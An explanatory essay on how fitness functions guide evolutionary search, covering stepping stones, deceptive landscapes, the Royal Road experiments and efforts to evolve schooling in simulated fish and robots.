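# Writing objective functions for ambitious tasks and the stepping-stone problem in evolutionary search

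## Fitness functions, evolutionary search and stepping stones

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that look for solutions to a problem by repeatedly selecting and changing candidates. A program scores each candidate in a population using a formula called the fitness function, copies the better ones with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats. People use these methods in engineering, economics, biology and artificial intelligence, often when they can tell a good solution from a bad one but cannot work out a good one directly.

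For hard tasks, the fitness function is also hard to write. One reason is the stepping-stone problem. The path to a solution may lead through intermediate forms that earn no reward or score worse than the existing population, so selection removes them. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, made this argument prominent in work that they began in 2008 and set out at length in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). The question is whether a better fitness function would fix these failures or whether, in their words, "the problem may ultimately lie in the pursuit of the objective itself".

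### A small search, generation by generation

A lock with eight switches opens only when all eight are on. Opening it doesn't require evolutionary search, but the example is small enough to follow by hand. Each candidate is a row of eight digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and its score is the number of switches that are on. The program starts with four random rows. In each later generation, it keeps the two best rows, copies each once, and flips one randomly chosen switch in each copy. Scores are in brackets.

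| Generation | Kept | New |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10011011 (5), 11010010 (4), 01001010 (3), 00100100 (2) |
| 2 | 10011011 (5), 11010010 (4) | 00011011 (4), 11110010 (5) |
| 3 | 10011011 (5), 11110010 (5) | 10011111 (6), 11110011 (6) |
| 4 | 10011111 (6), 11110011 (6) | 11011111 (7), 01110011 (5) |
| 5 | 11011111 (7), 11110011 (6) | 11111111 (8), 11110111 (7) |

The lock opens in generation 5, after the program has tried 12 of the 256 possible settings. The flips in the table are luckier than average, so a typical run would take longer, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that luck. The flips are blind, and two of the eight produced worse settings (00011011 and 01110011). Selection dropped those copies a generation later and kept the improvements, which let them accumulate.

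The best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm, the genetic algorithm, goes back to John Holland in the 1970s. It usually adds recombination, which splices parts of two parents into one offspring. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) list several ways to choose parents in *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook on evolving neural networks. A program can draw parents at random with odds in proportion to their scores, or pick a few candidates at random and let the best of them reproduce. It can also keep only the top scorers, as in the table, which gives quick progress but can leave the population with little variety.

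In this example, the objective, meaning what the designer wants the search to produce, is an open lock. The fitness function is code that counts switches. The two are easy to confuse because a fitness function often measures closeness to the objective, in which case it is also called an objective function. The textbook's example is a robot that should fetch a ball and is scored on how close it gets to the ball. A robot that rolled up to the ball and stopped would score very well without fetching anything.

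### Recognising success and ranking failures

A fitness function has to identify success, so that the program can stop and return the right candidate. It also has to rank failures, because every candidate is a failure until the very end, and the search can progress only by selecting among them. The ball-fetching score is bad at identifying success. For ambitious tasks, a function that identifies success perfectly but ranks failures badly is more troublesome.

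Suppose the designer scores a setting 1 if it opens the lock and 0 if it does not. This score identifies success exactly, but 255 of the 256 settings tie at zero. When scores tie, all the selection rules above pick parents at random, so the search becomes guessing. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings, so a lock with 20 switches has 1,048,576.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated almost exactly this case in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one pattern of present and absent connections gave any advantage in reproduction. Evolutionary search alone never found that pattern. They then let each gene take a third form, a question mark, which let the organism set that connection during its lifetime by repeatedly trying random settings. With this change, the population found the pattern after far fewer than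 a million organisms.

If an organism's fixed genes are all correct and it has *q* question marks, each trial succeeds with probability 1/2^*q*. With ten question marks, an organism that ran 1,000 trials would have about a 62 percent chance of success; with five, it would be almost certain to succeed. With learning, then, organisms that were partly right did better than organisms that were wrong, and those that were nearly right did better still. Learning ranked the failures without changing the definition of success, and that was enough to guide evolution. Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem, and they said that it is hard to know what shape real evolutionary problems have, so the result describes a limiting case and does not measure how common such cases are.

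A fitness function can rank successes finely while giving every failure the same score. Risi and colleagues, in *Searching for / utilizing diversity*, describe a task that Mouret and Doncieux devised in 2009, in which a wheeled robot moves among seven lights, numbered 0 to 6. Only light 0 is on at the start, and driving onto a lit light switches on one or two others. The robot has to reach light 6, and the shortest route goes through lights 0, 4 and 5. The score depends on how long the robot takes to reach light 6, so it separates fast robots from slow ones, but a robot that gets only as far as light 5 scores the same as one that never moves.

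The count of switches worked so well because whoever wrote it already knew the combination. To count the switches in the right position, you have to know the right position of each. Someone who had only the lock could write only the all-or-nothing score.

### Landscapes, local optima and deception

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured the possible combinations of genes as a topographical map, with height standing for fitness, so that good combinations form peaks and bad ones valleys. Dietrich and Skipper note that this is reputed to be one of the most famous metaphors in the history of biology. In evolutionary search, the ground is the set of all candidates, neighbours are candidates that differ by one small change, and the height is whatever the fitness function returns, so selection pushes the population uphill.

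The picture is loose, since each setting of the lock has eight neighbours, which a map can't show, but it makes the difference between the scores easy to see. Under the count of switches, the landscape is a single smooth hill, and every uphill path ends at the open lock. The all-or-nothing score turns the same 256 settings of the same lock into a flat plain with one spike. The fitness function and the kinds of change that the program allows together determine the landscape. This is why, when a search fails, Lehman and Stanley attribute a rough or uninformative landscape to the fitness function, provided the search's other settings are reasonable.

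A landscape can be worse than the plain. Suppose the score is the number of switches that are *off*, except that the open lock scores 9. The open lock still gets the highest score, so the function identifies success correctly. But scores now rise steadily towards the setting with every switch off, which scores 8, and flipping any one switch from there lowers the score to 7. That setting is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it although a better candidate exists elsewhere. The only candidates one flip away from opening the lock have seven switches on. They score 1, the lowest score in the landscape, so selection would remove them first.

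Candidates like these are stepping stones, intermediate candidates from which small changes can lead to the solution or to the next stepping stone. A stepping stone need not resemble the solution or score well. Deception occurs when a rising score leads the search away from the objective, as happens here with the count of "off" switches.

Deception usually comes from scores that look sensible. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with the finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. The goal is to get the fingers out, so the natural score is how far apart they have moved. But pulling them apart tightens the weave. The trap opens when the fingers are first pushed together, which lowers the score. Lehman and Stanley also give the example of two-legged robots that cannot yet walk. A score for distance may favour the robot that falls the farthest, and getting better at falling forwards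 probably does not lead to walking.

"Deceptive" is also used more broadly in the literature. Lehman and Stanley apply it to any problem where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time, which would include the flat plain. The narrower sense is more useful for diagnosing a failure, because a score that gives no direction and a score that leads the wrong way are different faults and may need different repairs. Lehman and Stanley also report a way to quantify deception, proposed by Jones and Forrest in 1995, which measures how well the score tracks the true distance to the goal. The match is perfect for the count of switches and almost exactly backwards for the count of "off" switches.

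A larger population does not reliably help. Once one kind of candidate outscores the rest, its descendants fill the population, and recombining near-identical parents produces little new. Researchers call this premature convergence. Random mutation continues, but a population gathered on one peak has to cross the valley by chance, with selection working against it at every step.

### Neural networks that control robots

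Many experiments on stepping stones evolve controllers, the programs or networks that turn a robot's sensor readings into actions. A neural network is a convenient controller because it is just a set of numbers. Each sensor reading enters at an input node and travels along connections, each of which multiplies the value by its own weight. A node adds up the values it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes on the result. The values at the output nodes drive the motors. The program repeats this calculation many times a second, or at each step of a simulation.

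Lehman and Stanley simulated a robot that has to find its way through a maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions. Four more act as a compass, each switching on when the goal lies in its quarter of the robot's surroundings. Two outputs turn the robot and drive it forward or back. With the usual constant input added, a network that connects every input directly to both outputs has 22 weights. This list of 22 numbers replaces the row of eight switches. The program builds a network from each list, lets it steer the robot for a fixed time, scores what the robot did, and copies the best lists with small random changes.

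The score depends on a candidate's behaviour, but the random changes alter its weights, and the relation between the two is irregular. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, and one small change can make a robot turn left where its parent turned right. So a candidate's neighbours in the landscape may not behave like it.

The method is attractive because the designer specifies what the robot should do but not how. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, argued that good robot controllers have too many interacting parts for people to design by hand, and that evolution needs no assumptions about how to produce a behaviour as long as the evaluation function includes it. Their group at the University of Sussex hung a small camera-equipped robot from a motorised frame so that a computer could test one controller after another on real hardware. The genes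 specified both the network and which three circular patches of the camera image it received. Because the designer specifies so little else, nearly all of their intentions are expressed through the fitness function.

The exact wording of a fitness function matters, as a test described in *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* by Risi and colleagues shows. A simulated two-legged walker has to cross random terrain, and it solves the task if it averages more than 300 points over 100 trials. When the program scored each network on a single trial, the best one later averaged only 220 to 230, because weak walkers that happened to get easy ground outranked better ones. Scoring each network by its average over 16 trials took 16 times as much computation, and the result passed 300. The better score fixed the problem here because the fault was noise in the ranking. Averaging would not help if the fitness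 function gave walkers higher scores for learning to fall farther.

The maze robots evolved under a method called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which changes a network's structure as well as its weights. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) start with the smallest possible networks, whose inputs are wired directly to outputs. Random changes then occasionally add a link between two nodes, or add a node by splitting an existing link in two. Each new piece gets a permanent number, so the program can line up the matching parts of two differently shaped networks when it recombines them. New structure usually lowers the score at first, because its weights have had no time to adjust, and ordinary selection would delete it at once. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species of similar networks that compete mainly among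 themselves, and it divides each network's score by the size of its species, so that a species gains no offspring merely by being large. This gives a new structure some generations to become useful, which helps with one sort of stepping stone, the kind that is worse only until its weights are tuned. The ranking inside each species still comes from the same fitness function, and Lehman and Stanley point out that methods that preserve variety this way can still fail where local optima are everywhere.

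## The argument that ambitious goals are harder to score

Lehman and Stanley argue that for ambitious goals, fitness functions often favour the wrong candidates. They first made the argument in a conference paper, *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). They put it most forcefully in a book chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), which proposes that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The argument has four premises:

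1. A score is only a heuristic, a rule of thumb for picking out promising candidates. A mutation can raise the score and still take a candidate further from the objective.
2. An ambitious goal lies many small changes away from anything in the starting population, so the search has to pass through many intermediates. (Lehman and Stanley mostly leave this one implicit.)
3. The intermediates need not resemble the goal. Humans, for example, look little like their flatworm ancestors.
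4. Nobody knows the intermediates in advance, so the designer can't simply write a score that rewards them.

If this argument is right, a score that measures closeness to the goal gives less guidance as the goal becomes more ambitious, and a search that follows the score will probably get stuck at a local optimum.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about resemblance, which is too weak to support the conclusion. Lehman and Stanley take the claim from John Stuart Mill, who thought it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon must, or probably will, resemble the phenomenon. They add that typical fitness functions rest on this fallacy. But an intermediate can still resemble the goal. A robot that can take four steps is a lot like one that can cross a room, and a score for distance rightly ranks it above a robot that can take two. Only evidence from actual tasks can show whether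 the useful intermediates *usually* look unpromising. Lehman and Stanley appeal partly to the experience of practitioners, who find that evolution fails more often as objectives become more ambitious.

### Goals that are hard to define and goals that give no guidance

"Hard to score" can mean that nobody can say exactly what the goal is, or that the goal is clear but measuring closeness to it doesn't help a search get there. People often confuse these two claims. In 2008, Lehman and Stanley offered a rule of thumb that the more ambitious the goal, the more likely local optima are to trap the search. By the time of *Abandoning Objectives*, they had added that it also becomes harder to "articulate an appropriate objective function", citing work on coevolution and on simulated fish that failed to school.

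*The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence* (Channon, 1996), a master's dissertation at the University of Sussex, is an earlier and purer example of the claim about definition. Channon proposed dropping the fitness function because we cannot specify what intelligence is. Natural evolution has no explicit evaluation. Organisms live, may reproduce, and die, and new abilities emerge from their interactions with each other and their surroundings.

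Channon built a small world on these lines. Most runs used a grid of 400 squares, populated by individuals with evolving neural networks. Each could turn, step forward, and try to mate with or kill whatever was in front of it. Channon used no formula to score them. Early on, individuals that spun on the spot while constantly trying to mate or kill did well. Individuals that killed and moved forward came next, and later some whose networks contained loops that kept them active when no others were near. Runs usually ended when efficient killers had wiped out most of the population. Channon suspected that some individuals had learned to recognise their own kind, but their networks had too many connections for anyone to be sure, and the dissertation calls the project a "probable success". The search could run without a definition of intelligence, but this didn't help Channon decide whether any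 had appeared.

Most of Lehman and Stanley's own examples have goals that are easy to score. The exit of a maze is at a known point, and the distance a robot has walked can be measured. The search can still fail, even though these goals need no further definition.

The two problems need different fixes. If the goal is hard to define, the fitness function can't reliably identify success, and a clearer definition or a human judge may help. If the goal is clear but gives no guidance, the function identifies success perfectly but ranks failures badly, so refining the definition doesn't help. Evidence of one problem is also not evidence of the other. For example, a search may reach the maximum of a score without getting stuck in a local optimum, and still produce something nobody wanted because the score defined the goal badly.

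### Plateaus, valleys and slopes that point the wrong way

A score for a clear goal can fail to guide a search in three ways. It can form a plateau, like the all-or-nothing score, or a slope that leads away from the goal, like the count of "off" switches. It can also contain a valley, a band of lower-scoring candidates between the population and better ones.

Lehman and Stanley use the two-legged robot in all three of their papers, but describe a different one of these landscapes each time. In the 2008 paper, the landscape is a plateau because the robot falls over on every attempt, which hides any improvement in how its legs swing. In *Abandoning Objectives*, it is a valley because a controller that discovers a swinging motion falls and scores lower. In the chapter, the slope points the wrong way because the score rewards the robot that falls the farthest. All three could be true of the same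 robot at different stages. A designer would want to know which one applies, because a finer-grained score could fix the plateau, while stronger selection would push the search further down the wrong slope.

The time a search needs to cross a valley of lower scores is easy to calculate for the Jump function, a standard test problem in the theory of evolutionary algorithms. An example is a lock with 100 switches that opens when all are on. The search stores one setting of the switches. On each try, it copies that setting, flips each switch in the copy with probability 1/100, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

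First suppose that there is no valley and the score is the number of switches that are on. If *i* switches are still off, the copy improves whenever it flips one of those *i* and leaves the other 99 switches alone. For any particular switch, the chance of this is 1/100 × 0.99^99, or about 0.0037. The chance of an improvement is therefore at least 0.0037 × *i*, and the expected wait is at most about 270/*i* tries. A random starting point has about 50 switches off, so the whole climb takes at most

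270.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 1,217 tries.

Now add a valley of width *k*. The score rises as before until 100 − *k* switches are on, drops below all of those scores for any setting with more switches on, and reaches its maximum only when the lock opens. A search standing at the edge has *k* switches off. It rejects every copy that lands in the valley, so a single copy must flip exactly those *k* switches and leave the remaining 100 − *k* alone. The chance of that is (1/100)^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), and the expected number of tries is

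100^*k* / 0.99^(100−*k*).

For *k* = 2 this comes to about 27,000, and for *k* = 5 to about 26 billion. Each further switch multiplies the wait by 99. A computer that checks a million locks a second would cross the wider valley in about seven hours, while a robot that needs 15 seconds for each trial would take more than 12,000 years.

The same lock can illustrate the other landscapes. Suppose all settings with 95 to 99 switches on have the same score, so a plateau replaces the valley. The search accepts ties, so it can move among the roughly 79 million settings on the plateau, and each try has, on average, about a 1 in 125 million chance of opening the lock. This is slow, but about 200 times faster than crossing the valley, where selection keeps returning the search to the edge.

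| Score for the 100-switch lock | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Number of switches on | at most about 1,200 |
| The same, with a valley that needs 2 simultaneous flips | 27,000 |
| The same, with a plateau over the last 5 switches | 125 million |
| The same, with a valley that needs 5 simultaneous flips | 26 billion |
| 1 if the lock opens, otherwise 0 | about 10^30 |
| Number of switches *off*, with the top score for an open lock | about 10^200 |

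In the last case, the search settles with all 100 switches off and then has to flip them all at once. Blind guessing would need only about 10^30 tries, so using this score is far worse than using none.

These figures show how much a valley slows the search, but not how often real tasks contain one. Distance alone adds relatively few tries. With 1,000 switches and no valley, the climb takes at most about 18,500 tries, only about 15 times as many as for a goal a tenth as far away. Ambition is therefore a problem only if longer routes are also more likely to contain valleys or other bad stretches, which is plausible. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of lowering the score, a given route of ten steps would be free of valleys 90 percent of the time, and one of 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time. But there may be many routes to a distant goal, and the search needs only one.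 Evolution can also go around a valley if the landscape has enough dimensions, or cross it by recombining two parents.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

Lehman and Stanley argue that no search method, however clever, can work on all of these landscapes, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. According to this theorem, all search methods that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates.

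If a program has tested some of the settings of a lock, and every possible table of scores is equally likely, the scores it has seen carry no information about the rest. For every table in which an untested neighbour of a good setting scores well, there is another that matches all the scores seen so far but in which that neighbour scores badly. Climbing uphill is then no better than trying the settings in numerical order.

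This rules out a universal cure for deception but adds little else to the argument. Nearly all the tables in that average have no pattern, and nobody wants to search them. The theorem also applies equally to easy and ambitious goals, and to searches that follow the objective and searches that ignore it, since ignoring the score is just another way of choosing which candidate to try next. It therefore gives no reason to prefer novelty search. It does imply that any method that beats guessing must exploit some regularity in the task, such as the smooth hill formed by the count of switches. Whether ambitious tasks have regularities that a search could exploit is an empirical question.

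### Two measures of a misleading score

The word "deception" had a narrower meaning before Lehman and Stanley adopted it. David Goldberg introduced it in 1987 for genetic algorithms that rely on recombination. Holland's building-block hypothesis was that such an algorithm finds small patterns that score well and combines them into larger ones. A pattern fixes some positions and leaves the others free, and its score is the average score of all the candidates that match it. As Lehman and Stanley summarise the original definition, a problem is deceptive if combining the small building blocks does not lead to the best solution.

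The eight-switch lock is an extreme case when the score is one point for each switch that is off and 9 for an open lock. Settings with the first switch off average 4.5 points, and settings with it on average about 3.6. The same holds for every other switch. Even when seven switches are fixed, all off averages 7.5 and all on averages 5. All on scores higher only when all eight are fixed, by 9 to 8, so comparing averages for any smaller group of switches favors the wrong choice. Many problems are less extreme, and Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, generated functions with varying degrees of deceptiveness.

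This property is different from having a valley. In the 100-switch lock with a valley of width 5, turning on any single switch raises the average score by about one point, so the smallest building blocks all lead towards the open lock. But a search that relies on mutation still needs 26 billion tries at the edge of the valley.

Jones and Forrest's measure needs no building blocks. In *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, they correlate each candidate's score, *F*, with its distance from the best solution, *D*:

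*r* = cov(*F*, *D*) / (sd(*F*) × sd(*D*))

Here cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation, both over all candidates or a sample of them. Distance is the number of positions in which a candidate differs from the solution. The count of switches on falls by one whenever distance rises by one, so its *r* is −1. For a lock with 20 switches, the all-or-nothing score has an *r* of −0.004, and the count of switches off, with an open lock still given the top score, has an *r* of almost +1. Altenberg (1997) describes in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* how researchers interpret *r*. If it is 0.15 or above, they expect the score to mislead a genetic algorithm, and if it is −0.15 or below, they expect the problem to be straightforward. For values in between, they plot scores against distances and look for a pattern.

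Altenberg then built a problem that breaks the rule. The score depends on how many times a row of digits changes from 0 to 1 or back, with fewer changes scoring higher, and the best row is all 1s. The correlation is practically zero and the plot shows no useful pattern, so the problem should be hard. But a genetic algorithm that used recombination without mutation solved it in all 200 runs with 24 digits and in 41 percent of runs with 50 digits. The successful runs with 50 digits tried about a million rows, or a billionth of the possibilities. Recombination cuts two rows at one point and swaps the ends, which can turn long stretches of identical digits into longer ones, so rows that differ in many digits may be only a few recombinations apart. When Altenberg measured distance in recombinations, the correlation predicted the result correctly. The distance between two rows therefore depends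 on what counts as one change.

Altenberg left open whether a problem could be hard despite a strongly negative correlation. For a search by mutation alone, the lock with a wide valley is such a problem. Its valley covers about 4 million of 10^30 settings, too few to affect the correlation, so *r* is −1 to many decimal places. A score can therefore be an excellent guide nearly everywhere and fail only just before the goal. A designer also cannot use the correlation to check the score for an ambitious task beforehand, because calculating it requires knowing the solution.

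Researchers disagreed in the early 1990s about how much difficulty deception explains. Whitley (1990), in *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search*, concluded that the only challenging problems are those with some deception, and Das and Whitley (1991) repeated the claim in a title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, was among those who thought the field had overrated the idea. One reason for doubt is that Goldberg's averages cover all possible candidates equally. A real population stops being a random sample as soon as selection starts, so a pattern that does badly on average may do very well among the candidates actually present.

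Jones and Forrest report that some deceptive problems are easy and some non-deceptive problems are difficult, which counts against a strict version of Whitley's view. On Goldberg's definition, then, deception is neither necessary nor sufficient for a search to fail.

### The Royal Road experiments

According to the fourth premise, designers don't know the stepping stones and so can't reward them. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, studied a case in which they knew every one. They divided a row of 64 digits into eight blocks of eight and grouped the blocks into pairs. Each block of all 1s earned 8 points. Each complete pair earned another 16, each complete half of the row another 32, and the complete row another 64, for a maximum of 256. Recombination was supposed to join blocks into pairs and pairs into halves, so the function should have made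 the solution easy to reach.

With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm found the solution after an average of 590 generations over 50 runs, compared with 1,022 without recombination, as the researchers expected. When they then removed the rewards for pairs and halves, the search sped up to 427 generations, although they had expected it to slow down without these intermediate stepping stones.

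The extra rewards were too large. A row with a complete pair of blocks scored 32 points, while a row with one complete block scored 8. Copies of the higher-scoring row took over the population within a few generations, along with any 0s they had elsewhere, an effect that Mitchell and colleagues call hitchhiking. Rows that had completed other blocks died out, and the search had to find those blocks again.

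*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, a follow-up by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, used an even simpler score, with 8 points for each complete block and nothing else. It compared the genetic algorithm with a hill climber that keeps a single row, flips one random digit at a time, and accepts the change unless the score falls. This hill climber needed 6,179 evaluations on average, compared with 61,334 for the genetic algorithm. Two other hill climbers, which move only when the score rises, never found the solution within 256,000 evaluations. A block with seven correct digits scores no more than a block with none, so each block is a small plateau that a method can drift across if it accepts ties.

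Mitchell and colleagues could predict how long the simple method would take. Finding one block takes about 301 tries. Finding all eight takes longer because more and more flips are wasted on blocks that are already complete. The expected total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 6,549, close to what they measured. They also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that samples all the blocks independently and never loses one. By their formula, it needs about 700 evaluations, so recombination could in principle have been much faster than the simple method.

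To get closer to that ideal, they lengthened the row to 128 digits, increased the population to 500, and replaced the steep bonuses with small equal increments for each level of completed blocks. The genetic algorithm then reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the simple method, though neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations.

These problems are artificial, as Mitchell and colleagues stress, but they show that even a designer who knows all the stepping stones can write a score that slows the search by rewarding some of them too much. This supports the view that good scores are hard to write. However, the tenfold gain came from changing the search method while keeping the same score, so a disappointing result does not always mean the score is bad.

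### Deception by definition

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm fails to solve it in a reasonable time. If an ambitious goal is one that current methods can't easily reach, then the claim that ambitious goals are deceptive is partly true by definition.

The definition also makes it easy to infer a cause from a failure without evidence. In the chapter, Lehman and Stanley follow it immediately with a second version, in which a deceptive problem is one where following the score leads to local optima. But a search can fail to reach its goal in a reasonable time because of a plateau, a noisy score or hitchhiking, none of which requires a local optimum. Lehman and Stanley intend the word "reasonable" to exclude failures that the score did not cause, but the Royal Road results show how much depends on that word. With the same score, two hill climbers never succeeded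 and a third succeeded quickly, so whether the problem counted as deceptive would depend on which one someone tried.

The claim can be tested if ambition has its own measure, such as the length of the shortest route through a maze, and if the experimenter checks separately why the search failed. One useful control is to keep the search method and change only the score. Lehman and Stanley do this in their maze and walking experiments, running NEAT with an ordinary fitness function and with a reward for novelty. If NEAT fails with the first and succeeds with the second, the first score was at fault. They conclude that the problem lies in pursuing the objective at all, but the comparison doesn't establish this because it tests only one way of scoring closeness to the goal, and another designer might have written a better one.

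## Simulated fish that failed to school

Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious goals are hard to define, and one of the cases they cite is a failed attempt to evolve simulated fish that swim in schools. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten (1996) reported the attempt in *(Not) Evolving Collective Behaviours in Synthetic Fish*. The fish evolved to gather and to scatter but never to school, and the researchers blamed the fitness function.

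Biologists use "shoal" for a group of fish that merely share an area. *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology* (Ward, Gobet and Kendall, 2001) describes a school as fish that move like a single organism, closely coordinated but without a leader. It cites an estimate that more than half of 20,000 fish species form schools at some point in their lives. Flocking in birds is much the same behaviour, and the experiments below treat the two as one goal.

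### The 1996 experiment

Zaera, Cliff and Bruten simulated their fish in three dimensions with realistic physics, including inertia and drag, so a fish could not stop or turn instantly. According to Ward and colleagues, the fish had two senses, vision and a lateral line. Real fish use vision to keep their distance and angle to their neighbours. The lateral line is an organ that detects changes in water pressure within a body length or two and helps fish avoid collisions. A neural network turned the sensor readings into swimming movements, and a genetic algorithm evolved the network.

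Zaera and colleagues based their fitness functions on definitions of flocking from the literature. They tried rewarding fish for moving at the same speed and for keeping a certain distance from their neighbours, according to *Evolving flocking in embodied agents* (Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019). Only two group behaviours evolved, aggregation and dispersal. Both are easy to score by the average distance between the fish, which is small in aggregation and large in dispersal.

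Zaera and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study, of real or simulated animals, that used "a quantitative scalar measure of schooling". They thought that schooling arises from many interacting factors that a simple formula can't easily capture, and that evolving it may be more work than programming it by hand. That would remove much of the reason for evolving it.

This diagnosis is hard to check because, as Ramos and colleagues point out, the 1996 paper did not specify the fitness functions or analyse the evolved behaviours in quantitative detail. A good test would be to program a school by hand and score it with the same function, but that function was never published. If the hand-made school scored much higher than the evolved fish, the function rewarded schooling and the search failed to find it. If the evolved fish scored just as high, the function defined the wrong goal.

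### Why one number does not capture a school

In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds produced convincing flocks of simulated birds, or "boids", by giving each one three rules. A boid steers towards the centre of its neighbours (cohesion), avoids colliding with them (separation), and turns to match their average direction (alignment). Most people who watch the result recognise it as a flock, and a fitness function has to express that judgement as a number.

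The average distance between fish won't do, because fish packed into a motionless ball would score very well. A measure of alignment has the opposite weakness. The usual one, called order, is

order = (1/*N*) × |e^(*iθ*₁) + e^(*iθ*₂) + … + e^(*iθ*ₙ)|

where *N* is the number of animals and each *θ* is the direction in which one of them is heading. In other words, draw an arrow of length 1 for each animal, lay the arrows end to end, and divide the distance from start to finish by *N*. The result is 1 if all the animals head the same way and 0 if half of them head north and half south. But fish scattered across an ocean would also score 1 if they all happened to be swimming north. Fish circling together around an empty centre, a pattern that real schools form, would score about 0.

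A designer can combine several measures, but must then choose which to include and how to weight them. *Efficient CPU-Optimized Parameter Estimation for Modeling Fish Schooling Behavior* (2023) adds up four terms, for alignment, spacing, progress towards a destination such as food, and the risk to each fish. It still describes a realistic fitness function for fish behaviour as a challenge.

The 1996 failure doesn't show that Reynolds' rules leave out some of the properties of a school. Ward and colleagues concluded that it did, because the rules "proved insufficient as a fitness function". But Reynolds wrote the rules as instructions that each boid obeys at every moment, and they work as instructions. When they are used as a fitness function, the program has to score a whole run by how well the animals complied, and the search has to find a network that complies. Either step can fail even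 if the rules describe flocking well.

### Scoring neighbours and scoring the whole group

Ramos and colleagues tested Reynolds' rules as a fitness function, this time with published formulas. They simulated wheeled robots 10 centimetres across, in groups of 5, 8, 11 or 16. Each robot had four sensors for the distance to its nearest neighbours and one for their average heading, all with a range of 25 centimetres. Every robot in a group used a copy of the same neural network. In each generation, the program tested 100 networks in 24 trials each, kept the best five, and filled the population with mutated copies of them.

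The score rewarded cohesion and alignment and penalized collisions. In early experiments the robots flocked but stayed near their starting positions, because the score did not reward travel. Ramos and colleagues therefore added a reward for moving up to 5 metres away.

Ramos and colleagues first scored each robot on its cohesion and alignment with the neighbours within its sensor range, as in Reynolds' rules. The robots flocked, but the group often split up, and changing the relative weights of the two scores didn't help. The researchers then measured both over the whole group, using order for alignment and 1 divided by the number of separate groups for cohesion. In a third version, they dropped the reward for alignment. They ran evolution 30 times with each version and tested the best network from each set of runs in 400 new trials.

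| What the score measured | Order | Groups at the end | Share of robots in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot against its neighbours | 0.90 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| The whole group | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| The whole group, with no reward for alignment | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

If 16 robots split into two groups of eight that drive off in opposite directions, every robot is perfectly aligned with its neighbours, so alignment scores 1 under the local version. Measured over the whole group, alignment scores 0 and cohesion falls to one half.

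With the whole-group score, the robots also evolved a way of gathering before they set off, which none of Reynolds' rules describes. Some robots may start a trial out of range of the rest. The robots drove in small circles for about 30 seconds, which let them find their neighbours, and then left together.

Alignment didn't need its own reward because a group that has to travel together does so most easily when its members face the same way. A designer who rewards every visible feature of a flock may therefore write an objective function with more terms than necessary.

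Ramos and colleagues changed the score but kept the robots and the search method the same, so the fragmented flocks must have come from the score. The best network under the local score averaged 2.70 points out of a maximum of 3, yet its groups split in almost half of the trials. The search had nearly maximised the score rather than getting stuck far below the top of the landscape. The designers wanted one large flock, but several small flocks could also score highly under their formula.

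### Predators in place of a formula

Other researchers evolved group behaviour without scoring it directly. Ward and colleagues coevolved prey and predators in a two-dimensional world and gave each creature an energy budget. In the main experiment, prey gained 20 units for eating food and lost 15 when a predator bit them, while predators gained 25 for eating prey. Creatures lost 1 unit for moving, 3 for a collision and 5 for mating. Those that had mated were more likely to become parents of the next generation if they had plenty of energy at the time.

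Over ten runs of 25 generations, with 20 prey and 10 predators, the average distance between prey was 122 units, compared with 152 at their random starting positions. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence of schooling. But the food lay in clumps, and the distance between prey and food fell even more, from 174 to 121. When the researchers removed the predators, the prey stayed almost as close together, at 131 units, and the difference was not statistically significant. The prey may have been close together only because they gathered at the same clumps of food.

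In another experiment, Ward and colleagues changed the energy values to favour moving close together. Mating now provided energy and eating plants provided none. They then saw what looked like schools, but observation was their only measure. The fitness function contained no term for schooling, but the energy values partly served the same purpose. Ramos and colleagues add that distances don't measure alignment, and that the published pictures show several groups of prey breaking apart.

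Later work gives better evidence that predators can make group behaviour evolve. In *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012), Olson and colleagues gave simulated predators an adjustable limit on perception that made it hard to single out one target among many similar prey. Because of this difficulty, called predator confusion, prey that stayed close together had enough of an advantage for swarming to evolve, with no reward for swarming itself.

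But the result depends on the predator. In a follow-up, *Exploring the coevolution of predator and prey morphology and behavior* (2016), the predators' visual systems evolved too. Prey evolved to swarm when predators had a broad field of view and to disperse when predators had a focused one, and the two populations cycled between these states.

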